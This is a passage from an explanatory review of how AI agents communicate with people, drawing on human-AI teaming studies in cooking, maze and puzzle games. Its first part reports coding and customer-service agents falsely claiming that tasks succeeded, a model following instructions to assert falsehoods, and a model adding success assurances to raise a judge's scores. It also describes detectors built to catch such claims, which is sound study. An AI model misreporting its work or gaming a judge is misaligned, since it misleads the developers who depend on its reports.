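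*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), another summary of the same card, describes recurring failures in 886 real sessions inside Anthropic. Mythos 5 sometimes skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort, and it presented guesses as facts. A model can therefore have a low rate in a test of summaries and still make false claims in daily work.

A later model, Mythos 5.1, did worse on another kind of honesty. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the model was more likely than recent Claude models to follow standing instructions to assert things it knew to be false. The coding agents above, by contrast, made false claims that nobody had asked for. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no long-running strategic deception, but an agent can wrongly report that a task is done without any such strategy.

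### Why agents make false claims

One proposed cause of false reports is how models are rewarded in training. If the reward depends on whether the code passes its tests, a false sentence in the report does not lower the reward. If it depends on another model's impression of the work, a confident report may even raise it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* suggests that such rewards may explain why false reporting has grown as a share of problems, but did not test this.

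In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), five language models read transcripts of customer service agents and judged whether each task had succeeded. Some agents had falsely claimed success, for instance by announcing a refund that was not in the database. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judges gave completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher to transcripts with confident phrases such as "successfully", whether or not the task had succeeded.

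The best combination of judge and prompt reached an AUROC of 0.65. This means the judge would rate a false success as more doubtful than a real one 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are no longer among the strongest models.

Yang and colleagues cite an example of this from the training of Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts what an agent will see after each action. The model learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, and its scores from a judge rose even though the predictions did not become more accurate. Not every judge is easy to fool, however. In another test they cite, a fixed persuasive answer with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons. This evidence shows that confident language can earn undeserved credit, but not that such credit caused the false reports in coding sessions.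 Showing that would require training similar agents with different rewards and comparing their reports.

The evidence is stronger for incomplete checking as an immediate cause. In the logs, agents drew conclusions from a test of one component or an upload to the wrong place, and Yang and colleagues classed 56 of the 339 claims as intermediate results presented as proof of a working function. But it is unclear from the logs why the agents stopped before the decisive check. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, the cause could not be determined from the conversation in 48.17% of the label assignments for self-reporting episodes.

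An agent may also give a false report while trying to be accurate, because it is mistaken about the state of the world. *From Language to Action* (2026) compared what language models controlling a simulated robot believed they had achieved with what the simulator recorded. Every model that failed any trials believed it had succeeded in some of them, and DeepSeek V3.1 believed this after every failure. Claude did not fail any trials, so its results can't show whether it would make this mistake.

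Agents may also make fewer false reports when someone else can check the result. In Advani's customer service data, agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the result independently, so if an agent wrongly said a phone was fixed, the customer could correct it before the conversation ended. This is consistent with the idea that independent checks prevent false reports, but the telecom tasks differed in other ways, and they were the only group with such checks.

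The model also makes a large difference. Across the eight models that Advani compared, the share of failures falsely reported as successes ranged from 13% to 79%. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, had the highest rate. Its reasoning tended to justify the claim of completion instead of checking it.

### Tying claims to records

Yang and colleagues propose that an agent attach evidence to each important claim. The report would separate finished work from unchecked work and, for each of these claims, name the version, the test conditions and the supporting record. The agent with the plugin could have said that the plugin started alone with a stand-in program, but that starting it with the real program was still untested.

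If the agent had shown the command's output, a reader could have seen that it didn't support the "All clean" claim, because the line listed only files checked and fixes made. For the pull request, a link to the 225 passing tests is evidence about the code, but to check the claim that the pull request was ready, a reader would also have needed a record of what it contained. Yang and colleagues have not tested whether reports in this form lead developers to make better decisions.

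Asking an agent to test its work more thoroughly may help less than expected. Wang and colleagues told a coding agent to write extra test cases and run its program on them from start to finish. Average scores rose from 39.2 to 48.9 on one task and from 29.6 to 31.2 on another, with three runs each, but both changes were within the normal variation between runs. They scored the agent's work rather than its reports, so it is unclear whether the instruction made the reports more truthful.

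### Detecting unfaithful claims

A second model can check a report before the developer relies on it. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra. FaithDetector receives the report and the records from before the agent wrote it, picks out claims it can check, and looks for the four kinds of problem. It gives a verdict, the evidence and a reason for each claim. For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

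They scored both methods by macro-F1, which combines two kinds of accuracy. Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct. Recall is the share of unfaithful claims that it finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

FaithDetector identified unfaithful claims with 90.93% precision and 86.98% recall, for an F1 of 88.91%. Its F1 on faithful claims was 97.21%. The macro-F1, which is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, was 93.06%.

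Macro-F1 gives faithful and unfaithful claims equal weight, even though faithful claims were much more common. The precision and recall figures imply that 484 of the 2,356 claims in the test were unfaithful. A detector that labelled every claim faithful would classify 79% of them correctly, but its macro-F1 would be only 44% because it would score zero on the unfaithful claims.

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
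|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| False alarms, out of 1,872 faithful claims | 42 | 78 |
| F1 for unfaithful claims | 88.91% | 67.92% |
| F1 for faithful claims | 97.21% | 92.93% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

FaithDetector missed 63 unfaithful claims, compared with 195 for the plain request. In one report, an agent said that a list had infinite scroll, which loads more items as the user moves down the page, but the code used a "Load more" button. Only FaithDetector caught the difference.

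FaithDetector can also be too strict. An agent reported that installing software packages had created a file. The file had not existed before, and the installation normally creates it, so the researchers accepted the claim. FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards.

The 12.64-point difference in macro-F1 is large (95% confidence interval: 9.71 to 15.49 points), but it may not be due to the four categories. FaithDetector had to judge claims one by one, while the plain request let the model mention only the problems that stood out. The test sessions also came from the same public collection that supplied the categories, although the researchers excluded sessions they had used during development.

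Advani found that much simpler detectors, which learn the words or sequences of actions that tend to accompany false claims of success, can work in a narrow setting. On customer service tasks absent from their training data, they reached an AUROC of 0.83 and ran 3,300 times faster than a language model judge. But a detector trained on one group of agents may fail when the agents or tasks change, so Advani recommends using it to choose which cases a person should review.

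Developers could also use a detector during training, with separate scores for the work and the report. Yang and colleagues suggest comparing an overstated, an accurate and an overly cautious report on the same work. The score for the work should be the same each time, and the accurate report should get the highest score for reporting. If training punished only false claims, an agent could avoid them by saying almost nothing. An agent trained against an imperfect detector may also learn to write false claims that the detector misses.

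## Whether communication improves what the team achieves

Even if an agent interprets an ambiguous command such as "one more" correctly, asks a sensible question and reports truthfully, the pair may score no higher than they would without communicating. Writing and reading messages takes time and attention that they could have used for the task. Researchers therefore also measure joint performance, which is how well the person and the agent do together in points, errors or time.

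### What a fair comparison needs

The clearest experiment would pair real people with two versions of one agent that differ only in whether the partners can exchange messages, and compare the teams' results. If the version with messages also moved faster or planned better for other reasons, the comparison would overstate the benefit of communication. If a program replaced the person, the experiment would leave out the effort of reading and typing.

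Speed is hard to equalise because a program can usually act faster than a person. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), a study of how agents steer their teammates, removed that advantage by advancing the game only after every player had chosen an action. It also banned talking, so it can't show what messages add. If a study allowed messages but still waited for every player to act, the game would also pause while players read and typed, so communicating would take no game time, although it takes time in a real kitchen.

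The task also has to give the partners a reason to cooperate. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) studied people playing Overcooked with four agents that did not talk. In one kitchen, neither cook could make a soup alone, while in the other, one cook could do everything as the partner stood idle. Useful handovers, such as one player putting an onion on the counter and the other picking it up for a soup, correlated strongly with the score in the first kitchen (r = 0.81) but only weakly in the second (r = 0.19).

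In the second kitchen, the agents failed to take up 70% to 98% of the handovers that people started, depending on the agent. A person could make up for this by doing more of the cooking. Better communication might therefore improve cooperation in such a kitchen without changing the score much. For the same reason, a high score is weak evidence that the partners understood each other.

### The Hierarchical Language Agent's scores

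Liu, Yu and colleagues had 60 volunteers play with their Hierarchical Language Agent and with the slow-model and fast-model versions from the command test. Fifteen volunteers played on each of the four maps. Each volunteer practised with all three agents, then played one scored game with each.

| Agent | Ring | Partition | Bottleneck | Quick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow model alone | 80.9 | 33.0 | 102.4 | 60.8 |
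| Fast model alone | 92.5 | 57.7 | 103.8 | 71.2 |
| Full agent | 114.4 | 100.3 | 130.3 | 117.2 |

The full agent had the highest average score on every map. Across the four maps, it scored 42% more than the fast model alone and 67% more than the slow model alone. Liu, Yu and colleagues summarise these gains as about 50%. Its lead over the fast model ranged from 24% on Ring to 74% on Partition, where cooperation is unavoidable. Individual scores varied a lot, with standard deviations of 19 to 50 points.

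However, all three agents could talk, so the experiment doesn't compare agents that communicate with agents that don't. The agents also differed greatly in speed. Only 27% of the slow model's attempts to serve a soup were useful, compared with 85% for the fast model and 100% for the full agent. An action that made sense when the slow model started thinking could be impossible by the time it answered.

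Some of the full agent's advantage had nothing to do with commands. In another test, the player chopped ingredients and said nothing throughout the game, and the full agent still outscored the fast model, mainly because it responded sooner. The command tests showed that the full agent also interpreted commands better, but the scores don't show how much speed and interpretation each contributed. Players could also pause the game to type, so typing a command did not have to take up any cooking time.

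### Playing with and without messages

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, came much closer to the fair comparison. They randomly assigned people to four groups, in which both partners, only the agent, only the person, or neither could send messages. They excluded 12 of the 80 participants because of missing data or passive play, leaving 68.

The partners made burgers in a ring-shaped kitchen with narrow aisles, where they could easily block each other. Both could see the whole kitchen, including what the other was carrying. The person played with the arrow keys and the space bar, and sent ready-made messages such as "We need beef" by clicking one of 11 buttons with the mouse. The agent combined fixed rules with advice from GPT-4o mini, a small language model, and wrote messages of fewer than ten words. Every 25 steps of a 500-step game,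 and whenever the person sent a message, the agent considered sending one.

Each person played three games with an agent that had a "theory of mind" module and three with an agent that lacked it. The module described the person's habits and likely plans. The table gives the mean, across all players, of their best scores with each agent.

| Who could send messages | People | Best score without the module | Best score with the module |
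|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 16 | 163.75 | 165.00 |
| Agent only | 17 | 168.53 | 169.71 |
| Person only | 17 | 175.59 | 168.53 |
| Neither | 18 | 177.22 | 180.83 |

Teams without messages scored highest, and teams with two-way messages scored lowest. The gap was 13 to 16 points, about the value of one lettuce burger.

Zhang and colleagues analysed the scores with a mixed-effects regression, which allows for some people being better players. They re-estimated it on 2,000 resamples of the data and applied a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard when there are many comparisons. They call the effect of communication on the scores significant but give no p-value for it in their results. In a rough calculation from the means and standard deviations, the gap between two-way messages and none is about 1.5 or 1.6 standard errors with either agent, below the usual significance threshold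 of about 2. The regression uses both agents' scores together, so it may detect a difference that this calculation misses.

The evidence on mistakes is firmer. Teams with two-way messages averaged 0.77 more mistakes (missed orders, wrong servings and fires) than teams in which only the person could send messages (p < 0.01). Using each team's best score from three games could also hide a game that a confusing message spoiled.

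Most people used the buttons to send fewer than one message per game, and only one person sent more than 15. The agent received too few commands for the experiment to show much about whether commands help an agent. Because people sent so few messages, the two-way teams played much like the teams in which only the agent could send messages. These two groups had the lowest average scores. If messages did lower the scores, reading the agent's messages probably did more harm than sending messages to it.

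The players' comments fit this reading. Most of those who received messages found them hard to follow during play and watched the agent's movements instead. Some noticed that the agent's words didn't match its actions. The messages did help players avoid jobs they read the agent was already doing. Players who could send messages said that sending them added to their workload and hurt their performance.

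### Four levels of talkativeness

A different group of researchers found that messages usually raised the score, at least when reading them took no time from the game. Liu, Shrutika and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 16 people play Overcooked with four versions of an agent:

| Version | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Inactive | Played without any language |
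| Passive | Answered and followed requests, but never spoke first |
| Active | Also suggested a strategy about every 20 seconds |
| Superactive | Told the person what to do at every step |

Each person played a 60-second game with each version on an easy, a medium and a hard layout, in random order, for a total of 192 games. The harder layouts had more dead ends, and the hard one also had soups that mixed onions and tomatoes.

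The passive agent did best on the easy layout, but the superactive agent scored higher than it on the medium layout. On the hard layout, the active agent did best, followed by the superactive agent and then the other two. Unrequested help therefore seemed more useful on harder layouts, as long as there wasn't too much of it.

Liu, Shrutika and colleagues give the passive agent's average on the easy layout as 83.6 points in one place and close to 40 in another. The higher figure fits their other results better. The four agents averaged 53.6 on that layout, so if the passive agent had scored 40, the other three would have averaged 58 and the passive agent could not have been the best. The 75% drop they report from the easy to the hard layout depends on the figure of 40. A fall from 83.6 to around 10 points would be 88%.

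The average scores on the medium and hard layouts were only 30.6 and 27.3 points, and one correct soup was worth 53. Many teams must have finished no correct soup in the 60 seconds, so serving one more or one fewer made a large difference to a team's score. Each agent played 16 games on each layout, so the ranking of the agents could easily change in a larger study.

The game also paused during talks about strategy until the person ended the conversation. A player could spend half a minute agreeing on who would fetch the onions without losing any of the 60 seconds, and could study the kitchen at the same time. The scores therefore include the benefit of these talks but not the time they took. In Zhang and colleagues' kitchen, the orders kept running while the player read.

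Even with this advantage, the superactive agent's advice could be a burden. On the hard layout, one participant complained about having to give it long instructions and said that "the robot/agent is not as smart as me." Liu, Shrutika and colleagues conclude that an agent should talk most when the task is too hard for the person but within the agent's own abilities. If the task is too hard for both, the agent should say less, because its advice will often be wrong and the person will have to work that out. This rule is sensible, but they didn't test it, since each of their agents kept to one level of talkativeness throughout.

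### When each partner has private information

In both kitchens, the players could see most of what they needed to know. *Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication* (Chen, Fried and Topcu, 2024) used a game that hides some of this information from each player. Two players take turns moving one shared piece through a maze towards a treasure. Each player sees a different set of walls, and only one can see the treasure. A wall stops only the player who can see it, so a piece that is stuck on one player's turn may be free to move on the other's.

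Chen, Fried and Topcu recruited 150 people to play five rounds with another person, with an agent that could exchange messages, or with a mute agent that used the same planning program. This design meets the main conditions for a fair comparison.

The talking agent used GPT-3.5 to turn each message into a simple label, such as "left" or "reject". If the agent asks, "Can you move left?" and the person replies that there is a wall, the agent labels the reply a rejection, records that the person can't move left from that square, and stops planning routes that depend on the move. If the person proposes a move but a wall on the agent's side blocks it, the agent explains that too.

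Pairs that could talk reached the treasure in fewer turns in four of the five rounds. An analysis of variance found a significant difference among the three kinds of team (F(2,627) = 10.53, p < 0.01), and a follow-up test found that teams with the talking agent needed fewer turns than teams with the mute agent (p < 0.05). The 627 degrees of freedom imply 630 observations, so the researchers apparently counted each team's five rounds separately. Rounds played by the same team tend to be alike, so the result is probably less certain than the p-values suggest.

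Sending a message in this game took time but did not use up a turn. Pairs with the talking agent still finished faster than pairs with the mute agent, or about as fast, in four of the five rounds. The information they exchanged evidently saved about as much time as they spent typing, or more.

The exception was the fifth round, in which a long wall cut off the treasure on one side of the maze. Human pairs did much better there than pairs with either agent. Chen, Fried and Topcu suspect that the players needed to agree on a plan several moves long, while the agent's messages covered only the next move. The agent also sent 17.6 messages per round to the person's 9.2, compared with about 7.3 for each player in human pairs.

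The comparison with the mute agent may overstate the benefit of talking, because a silent partner could do better than this one did. The planning program learned about the other player's walls only from rejected proposals, so without messages it learned nothing about them. A better silent agent could have inferred where the openings were from the squares the person moved through.

#### When a wrong guess costs little

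Messages are not always worthwhile, even when each teammate has information the other lacks. In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) designed a tabletop puzzle in which two players sort objects into four bins. Each player has only some of the clues (for example, that two objects belong in the same bin) and can't reach the bins on the partner's side. Sharing a clue or asking for one uses a move, just as placing an object does.

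The researchers trained versions of a small language model that could ask for clues, volunteer them, do both, or do neither. Thirty people played 360 games with them. Games with the silent version took about as many steps as games with the version that could do both, but players found the silent version more confusing.

One reason is that the agents could often guess. When copies of a model played together without messages, some versions still solved more than 81% of the puzzles, because they had learned which moves usually work. They also tried more placements that the rules did not allow. A failed placement and a question each use up one move, so a player with a reasonable guess may do just as well by trying it as by asking. In the maze, the agent could not try its partner's moves, so it could learn about the other set of walls only through messages.

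In games between two agents, agents that could only ask for clues generally did better than those that could only volunteer them. Asking gets an agent a clue it needs, while a volunteered clue may be irrelevant or already known. Performance also fell when the two agents differed in how they could communicate, such as when one could ask but its partner could only volunteer.

### Agents that call on the person

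Private information matters just as much in slower work, where an agent may not know a traveller's preferences or have permission to exceed a budget. In *Human Tool* (2026), Tang, Peng and colleagues tested an agent that leads the work. The person first fills in a questionnaire about their skills, their knowledge and the decisions they want to make. The agent then divides the task into parts and turns to the person when a part needs their judgment, knowledge or approval.

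The comparison system was an ordinary chat assistant that left the person in charge of the work. Both systems used GPT-4o, with the same tools and 15-minute limit. Sixteen people planned trips and another sixteen wrote story outlines. Everyone did one task with each system.

| Measure | Chat assistant | Agent that calls on the person |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of travel plans | 72.7% | 86.7% |
| Story score from a language model | 58.6 | 68.4 |
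| Share of story comparisons won, judged by people | 37% | 61% |
| Mental effort, stories | 87.9 | 70.6 |

All four differences were statistically significant. Mental effort also seemed to fall for the travel plans, but not significantly (p = 0.08). The travel result is the most convincing, because a program checked the plans against fixed requirements such as the budget and valid flight numbers.

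Both systems exchanged messages throughout, so this experiment compares two ways of communicating. It suggests that people contribute more when the agent asks for specific things at the right moment than when they have to manage the whole exchange. But the agent that made these requests also had participants' questionnaire answers and detailed instructions for guiding them, so better-timed questions may explain only part of the gain. Some participants felt "carried along" by the guidance, which could be a problem if the agent's plan were wrong.

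### Teammates that volunteer information

The results are weaker when an agent shares its beliefs or intentions unprompted. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) tested an agent that shared its beliefs about its teammate's goals. People felt the collaboration was better, but the team's performance did not improve. The paper also describes two earlier experiments in which robots or AI agents announced their intentions. People trusted them more, but performance did not improve significantly.

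People already know their own goals, so an agent that says "I think you want the tomatoes" gives them useful information only if the agent has guessed wrong and they correct it. Announcing its own next step is more informative, unless they can already see what the agent is doing.

Some studies have measured how much human-AI teams communicate, but the amount of communication is a poor guide to whether it helps. In the field experiments in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), people with an AI partner sent 56% more messages than people with a human partner and made 73% fewer direct edits to the text. They delegated more of the work to their partner, so giving instructions partly replaced doing the work themselves.

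*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) found the opposite pattern as the task became harder. Human teams talked slightly more, but teams with an AI member talked less. The researchers suggest that talking less may have contributed to the mixed teams' lower performance. Poor performance could also have reduced talking, since a person struggling with the controls has less attention to spare for it.

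### Why the results differ

Tambe's rule weighs the harm a message could prevent against the burden of sending it. The rule helps compare these experiments, which differed in how much the partners needed to tell each other and how burdensome it was to do so.

| Possible reason | Has an experiment varied it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | No | Players blame it for their difficulties |
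| Visible actions | Not together with messages | Players say they watch their partner instead of reading |
| Private knowledge | Partly | Messages helped more when the recipient knew less |
| Message quality | Partly | Better-chosen messages gave better results |
| Difficulty | Yes, in one small experiment | More talk helped on harder layouts, up to a point |

Time pressure may help explain why messages improved results in two of the games but not in Zhang and colleagues' kitchen. In the kitchen, a player who wanted to send a message had to reach for the mouse while the orders ran down. In Liu, Shrutika and colleagues' game, the clock stopped for talks about strategy, and in the maze a message did not use up a turn. The games also differed in many other ways, so a direct test would let some players in the burger kitchen pause to read and reply. All-human teams report similar problems. In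 *TeamBench* (2026), people worked in teams of three, with the information split among them. In 17 of 32 questionnaires, they named time pressure as a main cause of failure, and in 14 they named information that had not reached the right person.

The way people send messages may also matter. Players in Liu, Yu and colleagues' study could speak while they cooked, which left their hands free, but players in Zhang and colleagues' study had to click. Spoken messages might have done less harm in the burger kitchen, but neither team compared the two methods.

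The players in the burger kitchen could see everything except each other's plans. Zhang and colleagues chose burgers with overlapping ingredients so that a single action would not reveal which burger a partner was making, but players still preferred to work this out by watching. Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle experiment varied what the helper could see, but all participants could exchange messages. An experiment is still missing that hides part of the kitchen from some teams and lets only half of the teams with a full view, and half of those with a partial view, communicate.

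**Private knowledge** is the explanation with the best support. The maze experiment shows that messages can help when each partner knows something the other can't see, although private information didn't vary between teams. Das and colleagues' drone alerts also helped the least-briefed people most, and in Ambig-SWE, questions made up for much of the missing detail. But the drone experiment compared two assistants that both talked, and Ambig-SWE used simulated users. The sorting puzzle adds the condition that there must be no easier way to get the missing information, such as guessing.

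Results from the drone alerts and the *Human Tool* agent both suggest that choosing messages well improves the outcome more than sending more of them. None of these experiments compared accurate and inaccurate versions of the same messages, so they don't directly measure how much bad advice harms the outcome. The agents also ran on older models, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. Current models should give better advice and act more consistently with what they say, so the low scores with two-way messages may partly reflect a weakness that has since shrunk. But people don't read or click any faster than they did in 2024, so messages still take time away from the task.

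Liu, Shrutika and colleagues varied the difficulty of the layout directly, and the best amount of talk changed with it. But a harder layout required more planning, gave the partners more ways to block each other, and made the agent's advice less reliable. These changes could have opposing effects on the best amount of talk, which may be why the superactive agent gained on the medium layout but fell behind the active agent on the hard one.

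### When people prefer the lower-scoring partner

Players' opinions of an agent do not reliably reflect the team's score. On Liu, Shrutika and colleagues' easy layout, more than half of the participants chose the inactive agent as their favourite, although it had the lowest scores. On one of the harder layouts, teams with the superactive agent scored almost twice as much as teams with the passive one, but 56% of participants preferred the passive agent and nobody preferred the superactive one.

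The same people rated the agents as more intelligent the more the agents talked, and trust rose in a similar way. Evidently, they could think an agent was clever and trustworthy without wanting to play with it. Liu, Shrutika and colleagues suggest that people enjoy a task most when it matches their skill, so help with an easy task is an unwelcome interruption. A simpler explanation is that people find it annoying to be told what to do at every step, even when the instructions work.

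In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, people felt that the agent with the theory of mind module understood them better (p < 0.001), but their scores with and without the module did not differ significantly. The module had raised the average score from 115.5 to 136 when the agent's partner was a fixed program. People can adapt to a less perceptive agent, which may be why the advantage did not carry over to human players.

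Players sometimes prefer the agent that performs best. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' study, they preferred the full Hierarchical Language Agent, which also had the highest scores. Its rivals were visibly slow, so players could easily tell which partner was helping. But in the sorting puzzle, the silent agent did no worse on the number of steps, and the players' only possible sign that something was missing was their own confusion. Twelve short games are unlikely to show how that confusion would affect months of work. Over that time, a person who can't follow an agent's actions may start checking everything it does or stop using it.
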